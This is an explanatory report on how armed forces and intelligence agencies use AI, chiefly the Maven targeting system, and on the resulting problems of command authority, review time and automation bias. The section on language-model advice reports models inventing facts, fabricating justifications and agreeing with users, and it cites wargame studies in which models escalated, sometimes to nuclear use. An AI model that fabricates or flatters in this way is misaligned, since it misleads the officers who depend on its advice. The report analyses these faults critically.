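# Military and Intelligence Dependence on AI, and the Command Risks of Unauthorised Use of Advanced Equipment

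## Command authority and the AI systems now in military and intelligence use

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, propose targets, translate intercepted speech, draft reports and guide drones. They are also giving small drones and anti-drone weapons to individual bases and combat units. Both developments affect command, the authority by which one person directs a force and is responsible for its actions. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, and most of the rest comes from Ukraine, Russia and Israel.

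Pentagon officials say that US forces identified and bombed more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining data, identifying targets and assigning weapons. They struck an average of about one target every three minutes. Each decision may have taken longer than that, since many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets long before. But the commander at the top of such a campaign is responsible for every target and cannot check 2,000 target files in four days.

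Equipment raises a different problem, because a base commander who lawfully holds a counter-drone weapon can fire it without first telling a helicopter crew or neighbouring brigade that is using the same airspace.

### How authority reaches a unit

The chain of command is the line of people through whom authority over a force passes. In the United States it runs from the President down to the most junior private, according to NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University. Commanders can let subordinates decide and act in their name, but under an older US Army manual they can delegate only authority, not responsibility. The subordinate answers to the commander for using the authority well, and the commander still answers for the outcome. Software fits badly into this arrangement because nobody can hold a program accountable, so whoever relied on it keeps all the responsibility.

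Suppose an army gives the defence unit at an air base a new missile launcher for shooting down drones. The unit now has authority to hold the launcher, which means to store, maintain and train on it, but it needs separate authority to use it. In an American theatre of operations, the overall commander appoints an area air defence commander, who controls the power to identify an aircraft as hostile, to commit a weapon against it and to engage it. That officer may delegate these powers to regional or sector commanders and further down, according to the US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding doctrine advisory. Until the base receives some of these powers, the unit may fire the launcher only in self-defence.

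Even then, the crew needs authority to fire at that time and place. Rules of engagement are orders that set general limits on the circumstances in which a unit may fight, whom it may fight and how much force it may use. A weapons control status tightens or loosens those limits as the situation changes. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly; under "weapons tight", only at what it has positively identified as hostile; and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a specific order. The launcher may also have a base defence zone, a block of airspace that extends no further than the base's short-range weapons can reach and has its own entry and exit procedures. A crew that is free to fire at nine o'clock may have to hold fire at ten because friendly helicopters are due.

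Every set of American rules of engagement preserves self-defence as an exception, but special instructions determine whether it covers the defence of others. A crew under "weapons hold" may shoot at a drone diving on its launcher, but its right to shoot at one diving on the fuel depot next door depends on those instructions.

An officer can command a unit without controlling its fire, so a colonel may have the authority to move a battery but not to open fire with it. Under the US Army's air-defence manual, Army commanders command the air-defence units, but the joint force commander's directives and delegated authorities govern control of their fire.

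Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, can establish prohibited or restricted airspace over a base in the continental United States, and base commanders there normally act under standing rules for the use of force or under federal law. For instance, the FAA has closed the airspace above the Navy's ballistic-missile submarine bases in Georgia and Washington state, and a separate statute lets the Navy act against drones there. The US Air Force acknowledges that these permissions can delay the response to an attack if nobody settles them in advance.

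The same distinctions apply to software, though armed forces rarely spell them out. Terrill reports that the Marine Corps' new Maven licence, which took effect on 1 October 2026, lets personnel at any level obtain accounts on the networks they already have permission to use. An account gives them authority to hold the software, but does not settle which decisions a battalion may base on Maven's output, or under what conditions. The Corps is to publish further guidance separately, including an implementation plan. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use decision-support software, much as they would for a weapon.

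### Unauthorised and uncoordinated use

Unauthorised use is the use of equipment or software by someone who lacks the authority to use it in that way. Examples include a launcher crew that fires under "weapons hold" with no claim of self-defence, and a staff officer who puts secret documents into a chatbot that the service has not approved. Uncoordinated use is use that the user's superiors permit, but that others who share the airspace, network or battlefield were not told about or did not agree to. For example, a brigade may launch a drone with its commander's approval, and a nearby battery that was not told of the flight may shoot it down, even though everyone involved obeyed orders.

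Passwords, locks and discipline can stop a person who has no permission, but when the person does have permission, the force needs a shared schedule, a common map or a telephone call. Such cases are likely because, under the definition in the Joint Staff's *Mission Command*, a commander's authority covers only the forces assigned or attached to that command. A brigade commander cannot give orders to a battery across the valley that belongs to another command, so coordinating the two requires a common superior or a procedure that both follow.

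That procedure exists for aircraft. The US Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude* (2023) explains that an airspace control authority publishes an order, usually good for 24 hours, stating who may use which block of air and how. Small drones strain this system because they are hard to detect and identify, and planners typically leave them off the daily flight schedule unless their altitude could bring them into conflict with other aircraft. The Air Force maintains that existing doctrine is sound and that the problem is the number of drones. But its list of unanswered questions includes who has the authority to prevent friendly fire when crewed aircraft, drones, loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to attack) and artillery compete for the same low airspace.

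The wording of an order can determine which of the two kinds of misuse has occurred. If the brigade's permission to fly had been conditional on notifying the battery, launching without notice would have been unauthorised.

### Advice, approval and autonomy

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets, assessments or courses of action, but leaves the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that such systems date from the 1970s, when programmers wrote their rules by hand, and that machine learning now derives the patterns from data. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The definition does not mention AI, and a weapon can meet it without any. Israel's Harpy drone,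 which could find and destroy enemy radars on its own from the early 1990s, arguably met it without AI, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

A range of weapons falls between these, with a person somewhere in the process. Specialists speak of a human "in the loop" when an operator must approve each engagement, and "on the loop" when the weapon proceeds by itself under an operator who can stop it. If the operator does nothing, whether from distraction, overload or a jammed radio, the first kind of weapon does not attack, while the second goes ahead.

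The same hardware can often serve as an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, depending on standing orders. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, as Just Security notes. The Pentagon also counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. If a brigade sends a swarm of drones against such a formation and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, Just Security finds it unclear whether the drones may then pursue the tanks one by one, and how far the commander who approved the original target would be accountable for the result.

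*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that any program able to select and engage targets without further human intervention should count as an autonomous weapon, whether it runs inside a munition or is command software directing munitions from a headquarters. Wood and colleagues want each type of system debated separately because the dangers differ. Target-recommending software lets people offload the decision about whom to kill, while an autonomous weapon mostly raises doubts about reliability. The two positions are closer than they look, since the CSIS definition would still leave out software whose proposals a person must approve. Neither accounts for how much thought goes into the approval, so an officer who accepts a target after ten seconds is as much "in the loop" as one who studies it for an hour.

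### What is in service in late 2026

Maven is the targeting platform with the fullest public record. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's statement that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, about 340 a day. Both officials were promoting the system, and the strike figure does not show how many strikes were correct. According to CSIS, Palantir's platform was developed around intelligence and targeting, and it does not plan missions or keep thousands of drones out of one another's way.

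Volunteers began Ukraine's Delta system in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and added drone deconfliction, friend-or-foe identification and live video with AI analysis as units asked for them. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units already use a civilian-made system, Glaz/Groza. Israel's army uses Lavender, which ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat, and Gospel, which does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Israel says that a human operator must approve every lethal or destructive action. As Wood and colleagues point out, outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so evidence about its error rates and the care taken over approvals rests on those analysts' accounts.

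The Pentagon's use of language models has grown quickly. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* quotes the department's AI chief as saying that perhaps 80,000 people there used AI before GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI portal, opened in December 2025, and that up to 2 million a week used the portal by September 2026. The portal started with Google's Gemini and later added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, for a workforce of 3 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The Pentagon has also signed agreements for classified work with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. These cover networks that handle secret data and "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense (2026) explains as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Intelligence staff also use narrower tools. The American firm Primer says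 its software picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and summarises it.

CSIS estimates that drones now fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Most still need people, and it takes three to six to hit a single target with one first-person-view drone. Some functions are already automated. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that carry a drone to its target after jamming has cut the radio link, and automatic target recognition is routine. Accounts of Russia's V2U drone conflict. Just Security cites reports that it can find, choose and attack a target without an operator. CSIS calls it fully autonomous but also writes that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the V2U can choose targets in some conditions, but nobody outside Russia can vouch for its reliability. Just Security found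 no report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no direct Pentagon statement that it has not.

Counter-drone weapons get less attention than any of these, although more people have the authority to fire them. The area air defence commander assigns large missile batteries, such as Patriot, to protect listed sites. Shorter-range weapons, including the Phalanx gun, the Avenger missile vehicle and purpose-built counter-drone systems, usually belong to the individual services, which often also have authority to defend their own bases.

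### Dependence and the removal test

An organisation's dependence on a system is better judged by what it could still do without it, how fast and how well, than by how heavily it uses it. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports an example from the leader of the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, who said that the task force and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had built an AI agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and another that cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. If the unit lost the cyber agent the week after it arrived, the task would take 85 hours longer each time, but the same people would still know how to do it. If the loss came two years later, after the unit had reassigned those people and trained their successors only on the agent, the task might not get done. Before-and-after figures measure only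 a tool's benefit, so a unit that wants to measure its dependence has to switch the tool off and try to do the task without it.

Dependence of capacity means that people could still do the work by hand, but not at the volume or speed that plans now assume. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. The Marine Corps has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Maven's newer uses include logistics, force readiness and budgeting data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Each of these changes saves effort but removes a fallback, unless units keep practising the old method.

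Dependence of supply means that the ability rests on an outside party that could withdraw, fail or fall out with the government. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon's classified agreements followed a contract dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over ethical limits on military and surveillance use. The War Department says it wants to avoid being locked in to any one AI vendor. Having eight suppliers should help, but they share some bottlenecks. The department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and a senior official said at the conference Harper covered that secure computing power is among its biggest challenges.

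Dependence of judgement means that people can no longer form a sound assessment, or check one they are given, without the system. Having eight models to choose from does not help an analyst who cannot read the raw imagery. The removal test is most likely to miss this kind of dependence. A failed reporting tool is easy to notice because the reports stop, but analysts who have lost the skill to question a target file will keep completing files after the system goes down, more slowly and with worse decisions. An exercise that counts only completed files will record the delay but not the worse decisions.

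## How an AI targeting system produces a commander's options

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 under Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, to search drone footage with computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones had filmed more than analysts could watch, and some footage was stored without being viewed. Google worked on the early algorithms but declined to renew its contract in 2018 after employees protested. Cukor then took a larger idea to Palantir. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) recounts that he wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack it. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, also wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven*, and seemingly independent press accounts of the system often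 rely on her reporting.

The first algorithms went to an American base in Somalia and performed poorly. They processed each video frame separately, so the markings on the screen flickered, and analysts soon stopped using them. Some sceptics changed their minds when an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps later refined the Maven Smart System in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, working with software companies in 90-day cycles, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024).

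Two products are now called Maven. NGA Maven analyses images for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from satellite and aerial pictures. The Maven Smart System combines those detections with other intelligence. Published figures often confuse the two. In May 2025, Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, announced that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* applies that number to the Smart System and infers from Palantir's claimed growth rate that it had about 80,000 users a year later. But the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Congress "over 50 thousand" in May 2026.

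### One detection, from sensor to strike

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a truck parked under trees beside a warehouse on the edge of a town. The truck could be a missile launcher or a water tanker.

The video enters Maven with many other feeds. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, citing Manson. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* gives a figure of more than 150, based on Palantir's demonstrations. The sources include satellite images, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. The software puts them on one map, while people decide which sources to connect and who may see them. Cukor says that before such tools, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time getting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Old and fresh information look alike on the map, which creates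 a new danger. A three-year-old record of what the warehouse contains may sit next to live video. Out-of-date intelligence reportedly led to the American strike that hit an Iranian school in February 2026.

Computer-vision models then scan the video and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles the military objects in their training images. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike sites. If the box around the truck is labelled "launcher", an analyst can accept, correct or reject the label. The models sometimes miss military objects and sometimes flag things that are not military, and they make more of these mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that an algorithm got worse when the weather changed. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American models were not ready for snow or tanks, so engineers retrained them overnight. In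 one reported set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps.

The analyst now looks for other evidence. Maven can lay radio intercepts, radar tracks and earlier images over the same spot, and a language model can search written reports for mentions of the warehouse. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time, such as a truck of this type arriving every Tuesday. The analyst has to judge whether a second source supports the first, because a radio signal from 300 metres away may come from a missile crew or from a taxi firm.

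If the evidence looks good enough, the analyst nominates the truck as a target. Maven moves it from the map into a queue, with its coordinates and images. In Scarlet Dragon, staff filtered such nominations down to the valid and lawful ones and ranked them. Correctly identifying the truck does not settle whether it is a valid and lawful target or how it should rank. Even if it is a launcher, the commander may want to leave it alone for a day to see where its crew goes.

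The next step is to choose a weapon. A recommendation algorithm compares the aircraft, artillery and drones within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an officer picks one. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a demonstration in which Stanley said commanders can do this by clicking on a screen. The algorithm can rank weapons only by the factors people give it. If it ranks by time alone, a large bomb that can arrive in five minutes will rank above a small missile that needs twenty, even if the target is beside a town. The system also passes on bad coordinates unchanged. Manson told Hendrix that in 2001 a targeting device in Afghanistan ran out of battery and restarted with its own position in place of the enemy's, and the missile struck the American operators.

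Military lawyers, called judge advocates, advise the commander on whether the strike is lawful, and staff estimate the likely harm to civilians. Maven can display civilian populations on the same map, but the experts Lyngaas interviewed for *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* say people should never let software judge how much civilian harm is acceptable. The law makes commanders responsible for keeping that harm as low as feasible, but it doesn't explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI. The file is the weak point, because a lawyer who reads that the truck is a launcher and the warehouse is an arms store will assess the strike on that basis and may never learn how doubtful both labels were.

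Maven then sends the request up the chain of command for approval. When Manson studied the system in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points at which people took part in the decision cycle. Software was replacing them at three and reducing them to supervisors at a fourth. Commanders kept the final decision to strike, and the Pentagon says they still do. But they can choose only from what passed the earlier steps, so if an analyst wrongly rejected another box an hour earlier, the launcher in it will not be on the list.

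After approval, an officer can order the strike and watch its effects from the same interface. Defense One (2026) lists battle damage assessment among Maven's components. Footage of a burnt-out truck shows that the weapon hit what the crew aimed at, but may no longer show what the truck was. If the assessor writes "launcher destroyed", the original guess that the truck was a launcher enters the database as a confirmed result, and engineers may later use it to train or test the detector.

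### Capacity, goals and targets struck

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives the best-known figures for Maven's speed, again from Manson: the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Processing a target falls well short of striking it. CSIS traces the claim of a fivefold gain to a single anonymous NGA official in Manson's book. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) gives the best first-hand figure for actual strikes.

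| Figure | What it counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day, rising to 5,000 | Targets Maven can process | Manson, in GZERO Media |
| Over 1,000 every 24 hours | Targets Central Command's system can attack, with room for more | Its former commander, General Kurilla, in Lyngaas |
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions Army leaders hope a unit will make, including decisions not to strike | Probasco |
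| Over 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck in Iran | CSIS |
| Upwards of 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck in Iran | Stanley |

The first day's strikes therefore used about a fifth of the claimed capacity, and the campaign average of about 340 a day used roughly 7 per cent. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but Manson cautions that the total need not be due to AI. The number of aircraft and missiles available also limits how many strikes are possible in a day.

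The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour was later reported as an existing capability. Probasco wrote in 2024 that Army leaders hoped for 1,000 good decisions an hour, and Whitworth repeated this as a "vision" in 2025. In 2026 Tom's Hardware wrote that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. It said Whitworth made the claim in March as NGA's director, but Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp had taken over the agency the previous November.

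### What the armed forces gain

Speed matters most against targets that move. If a launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes and a headquarters needs two hours to approve a strike, the launcher will be gone before the approval comes. Whitworth reported that one unit cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes during an exercise. Stanley told Congress that Maven had cut "targeting timelines from days into seconds" in the Iran campaign. In the same statement, he said that Central Command had cut the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. He probably meant different tasks, since software can look up a nearby aircraft in seconds, but synchronising targets across a theatre involves many people. Neither of his figures gives the time from first detection to an approved strike.

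Maven also lets a headquarters use information that would probably go mostly unreviewed without machines. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Terrill reports that, according to officials, Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, that would take 25,000 people working eight hours each. NGA expects the volume of data it receives to more than triple by 2032 (Bredenkamp, 2026, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*).

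Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercise matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people and which many consider the most efficient in American history. This compares an exercise with a war, and Probasco does not say how performance was measured. The figure of 20 also leaves out the engineers at the companies, at least 21 of them, that helped build and maintain the software. Soldiers could call on those engineers when an algorithm went wrong. A smaller cell saves money and gives an enemy fewer people to hit, but it also has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

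The evidence for greater precision is the weakest. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists model accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the objectives that NGA Maven has helped with. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in 'Year of AI,' Whitworth Says* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the agency had formally accredited two models under its own standards for accuracy, reliability and security. Better detection can help identify the right building, but it does not make a guided bomb land closer to its coordinates. In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, Stanley argues that people and machines who check each other will make fewer errors than either alone. That is plausible, since Probasco describes the old manual process as having many opportunities for error. However, the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the software had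 produced in Iran, so outsiders cannot test the claim against the campaign cited as evidence for it.

Stanley's method also makes early versions a poor guide to later ones. GovConWire reports that his team aims for 80 per cent success at first and then improves the tool with its users. This suits a program that drafts supply tables, but users of a detector may discover its remaining faults during a war.

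A country with perfect target detection could still choose the wrong war aims. Manson pointed out in April 2026 that the United States had struck a huge number of targets in Iran without achieving its aims, and she cited former defence secretary James Mattis's warning that "targetry" cannot replace strategy.

### Minutes per target

A headquarters with 20 people who only review proposed targets, each working a 12-hour shift every day, would have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of review time a day. That is an average of 14.4 minutes per target for 1,000 targets a day, or 2.9 minutes for 5,000. At the average rate of strikes in Iran, each target would get about 42 minutes. At 1,000 decisions an hour, day and night, each would get 36 seconds. If two people had to review every target, these times would halve.

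In 42 minutes a reviewer can replay the drone video, check the date on the warehouse record and call the analyst who labelled the truck. In 14 minutes she has time for perhaps two of those. In less than three minutes she can read the file and look for obvious errors, so her approval means only that she noticed none. In 36 seconds she can't assess the truck herself, so her approval relies on the software's general record.

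The team does not have to divide its time equally, though. If it dismisses 4,000 of 5,000 proposals after one minute each, it has 10,400 minutes left, which is more than ten for each of the other 1,000. It makes sense to hurry the dismissals, because a hasty dismissal usually means a missed target, while a hasty approval can kill people who were never a threat. But this works only if commanders accept the dismissal of four proposals in five. A headquarters that judges its staff by the number of targets struck will push them to hurry the approvals instead.

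A commander could instead approve the process as a whole and check a sample. If 2 per cent of 5,000 proposed targets are wrong, there are 100 mistakes. A team that carefully examines 100 files at random will find two of them on average, and has about a 13 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 100) of finding none. Sampling can reveal that a detector is performing very badly, but it does little to protect the people at the 98 or so wrong locations that the team would typically miss.

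The figure of 20 reviewers is an assumption. Manson told Hendrix that the military would have to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources support each target before anyone could judge whether staff vet targets adequately. She also reported on an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. No one could tell from his clicks alone whether he had fallen into automation bias or had grown confident in the tool because it had been right.

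Pentagon policy sets no minimum review time. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define what is appropriate. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. Manson disputes that reading because "appropriate levels" of judgement could amount to supervision.

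### Intelligence reports that no person has checked

A reviewer with three minutes relies on someone else having checked the reports, but in some cases nobody has. In June 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA was circulating intelligence "not touched by human hands", meaning that software had done the work from start to finish. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, these products are labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and a grid shows whether software analysed the image, distributed the report or both. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to have this information so they could ask further questions.

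Tom's Hardware later reported that Maven would start sending commanders fully machine-generated intelligence by June 2026. One of its quotations from Whitworth matches his 2025 remarks word for word, so the article may have mistaken an existing NGA practice for a plan. NGA has sent out some machine-only reports, but they were probably not its normal product by the summer of 2026. Bredenkamp's testimony of April 2026 describes analysts who use computer vision to sort images and send out intelligence faster, and doesn't mention reports that bypass them. In July an NGA speaker told an industry audience that automation of dissemination and validation was "the underexploited half", according to USGIF's *GEOINTeraction Tuesday*. Bredenkamp's planned blueprint for an "AI first organization" suggests that the share of machine-only reports will grow.

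When software also reads such reports, it can repeat one detection in several documents, which an analyst may mistake for independent evidence. In the truck example, suppose that 10 of every 100 trucks of that shape are launchers. The detector flags nine of the ten launchers and nine of the 90 harmless trucks, so a flagged truck has an even chance of being a launcher. Software turns the detection into a report. A language model then includes the launcher in its summary of the district, and another model repeats this in a weekly overview. An analyst who searches for corroboration now finds three documents that place a launcher beside the warehouse. If she treats them as three independent detections, she will put the odds at 81 to 1, or almost 99 per cent. The real chance is still 50 per cent, because all three documents rest on the same few seconds of video.

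People have always passed rumours round in circles like this, and intelligence services keep track of sources partly to catch them. Language models make the problem worse because they reword what they repeat, so the analyst's three texts do not look like copies. The example is hypothetical, and no public reporting attributes a strike to such a loop. NGA's label could prevent it if the label stayed attached to the claim each time a program summarised it. Manson has heard the argument that Maven makes its users more accountable because it tags every piece of data. Those tags would let an analyst trace the three documents back to one drone, if she thought to do so and had the time.

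### Advice from language models

Bateman and Manson explain that computer vision finds objects such as the truck, while language models speed up the steps between a detection and a decision. Lyngaas's sources credit Claude, the Anthropic model in Maven, with sifting data to flag potential targets. The two accounts are compatible if Claude was pointing analysts to sites it had found in written reports.

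CSIS lists several tools in Maven that let users upload documents and ask questions about them, or build assistants that draw on their own organisation's data. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives several proposed courses of action and selects one to pursue in the same window. The demonstration showed planned features, but it illustrates how software can narrow the options without making the decision. An officer who sees three options will usually pick one of them and may not consider others.

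A language model can invent facts and state them as fluently as true ones. Its summary of the truck's file might name a missile battalion that no source mentions. CSET warns that these models can also fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. They also tend to agree with the user. Asking "What shows that this is a launcher?" invites a list of supporting evidence, while an officer who asks "What could this vehicle be?" is more likely to hear about water tankers. GZERO Media reports that the US military knows about these faults but does not yet have sufficient fixes. Manson describes one safeguard, in which the model checks its answer before the user sees it. This may catch a careless error, but a model that checks its answer against the same mistaken report is likely to repeat the mistake.

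CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can reliably calculate a missile's flight time. Predictions of whether the enemy will retaliate are less reliable, because nobody has an accurate model of such decisions and wars provide little data to build one from. A list of options may still present the flight time and the enemy's likely response with equal confidence.

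Researchers have used wargames to test whether models also lean towards escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models that are now long out of date. Eight copies of a model each governed an imaginary country and chose each turn from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation, which was hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Newer results look more alarming. *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding. How'd we get here?*, a Fresh Air radio programme from March 2026, cites a study in which models in simulated nuclear crises chose the nuclear option 95 per cent of the time.

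The two results do not show that newer models are more warlike, because a game that opens in a nuclear crisis makes nuclear use far more likely than one that may open in peace. Models may also choose differently in a game than they would in a real crisis. Both experiments had models act as governments, whereas Maven's users ask for advice and can refuse it. The results are more relevant to what a staff should expect when it asks a model for options in a crisis. The list may include too many ways to attack and too few ways to wait, and an officer who reviews only the listed options will not find the missing ones.

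## Why people over-trust or ignore machine advice

An officer's trust in a system is well calibrated if she relies on it about as much as its record in similar conditions justifies. People can rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have raised doubt, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. A single mistake does not prove either tendency. If a detector is right nine times in ten and an analyst has nothing else to go on, she should follow it, even though she will be wrong one time in ten without being biased.

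Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission if she accepts the software's label "launcher" when the video plainly shows a water tank. She makes an error of omission if she misses a launcher in plain view because the software drew no box around it. In both cases, she has lost some control of the system she is supposed to supervise. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes this loss of control as a danger to the successful use of AI in general.

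### What "95 per cent accurate" can hide

Suppose drones film 10,000 objects and 2 per cent of them, or 200, are real targets. A detector finds 90 per cent of the targets but also flags 5 per cent of everything else. It produces 180 true alerts and 490 false ones, so only about 27 per cent of its alerts are right. Yet it has classified 9,490 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker can truthfully call it about 95 per cent accurate.

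Officers can easily confuse precision with accuracy. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, while accuracy is the share of all objects that the detector classifies correctly. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) quotes a senior American officer who wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from any strike system that has no person to hold accountable. This detector would just about meet the 95 percent standard for accuracy but fall far short of it for precision.

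A reviewer can correct much of this if she is willing to disagree with the software. If she passes every true alert and removes 80 per cent of the false ones, 98 false alerts remain and about 65 per cent of the alerts she passes on are correct. If she removes only 20 per cent of the false alerts, 392 remain and the figure rises only to about 31 per cent. But a reviewer who distrusts the detector may also reject true alerts. If she removes 80 per cent of the false alerts and 30 per cent of the true ones, the force misses 74 of the 200 targets instead of 20, and only 56 per cent of the alerts she passes on are correct.

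The same detector's alerts are right far more often where targets are common. On an exercise range where 20 per cent of the objects are targets, it would produce 1,800 true alerts and 400 false ones, so 82 per cent of its alerts would be right. A reviewer who learned to trust it there would over-trust it from her first day in a town full of ordinary trucks. The percentages in these examples are invented, but the effect applies to any detector that searches for something rare.

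### Planted errors in a flight simulator

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment behind much of this research as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* They had 80 student volunteers use a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Skitka's final report to NASA, in *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

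Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Over eight flights, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had an automated monitor that announced events and gave instructions for responding, and the other half had only the instruments. The experimenters told the students with the monitor that it could be wrong but that the instruments were always right. The monitor failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

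| Events | Correct responses with the monitor | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the monitor handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 where it stayed silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aided students missed about 41 per cent of the events that the monitor failed to announce, while unaided students missed 3 per cent of the same events. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65 per cent accuracy, but her averages work out to 59.) Aided students also followed about two-thirds of the six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent of the students followed all of them, even though the correct reading was on the screen the whole time.

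These students underestimated the monitor's reliability, guessing about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions. They relied on it anyway, so asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to predict how they will use it.

Both groups faced identical events, so the experiment shows that the monitor caused the extra misses. It does not show how often a targeting staff would make the same mistake. The students were earning course credit and nobody could get hurt, but they also had instruments they knew to be perfect. An analyst who doubts a detector usually has only blurred video to check it against.

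### Pressure, past accuracy and experience

Heavy workloads and short deadlines make people more likely to accept a machine's advice, because they lack the attention to check it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) treats this as settled by earlier research. Over-trust also has causes other than workload, since Skitka's student participants made more commission errors when they thought the task was easy.

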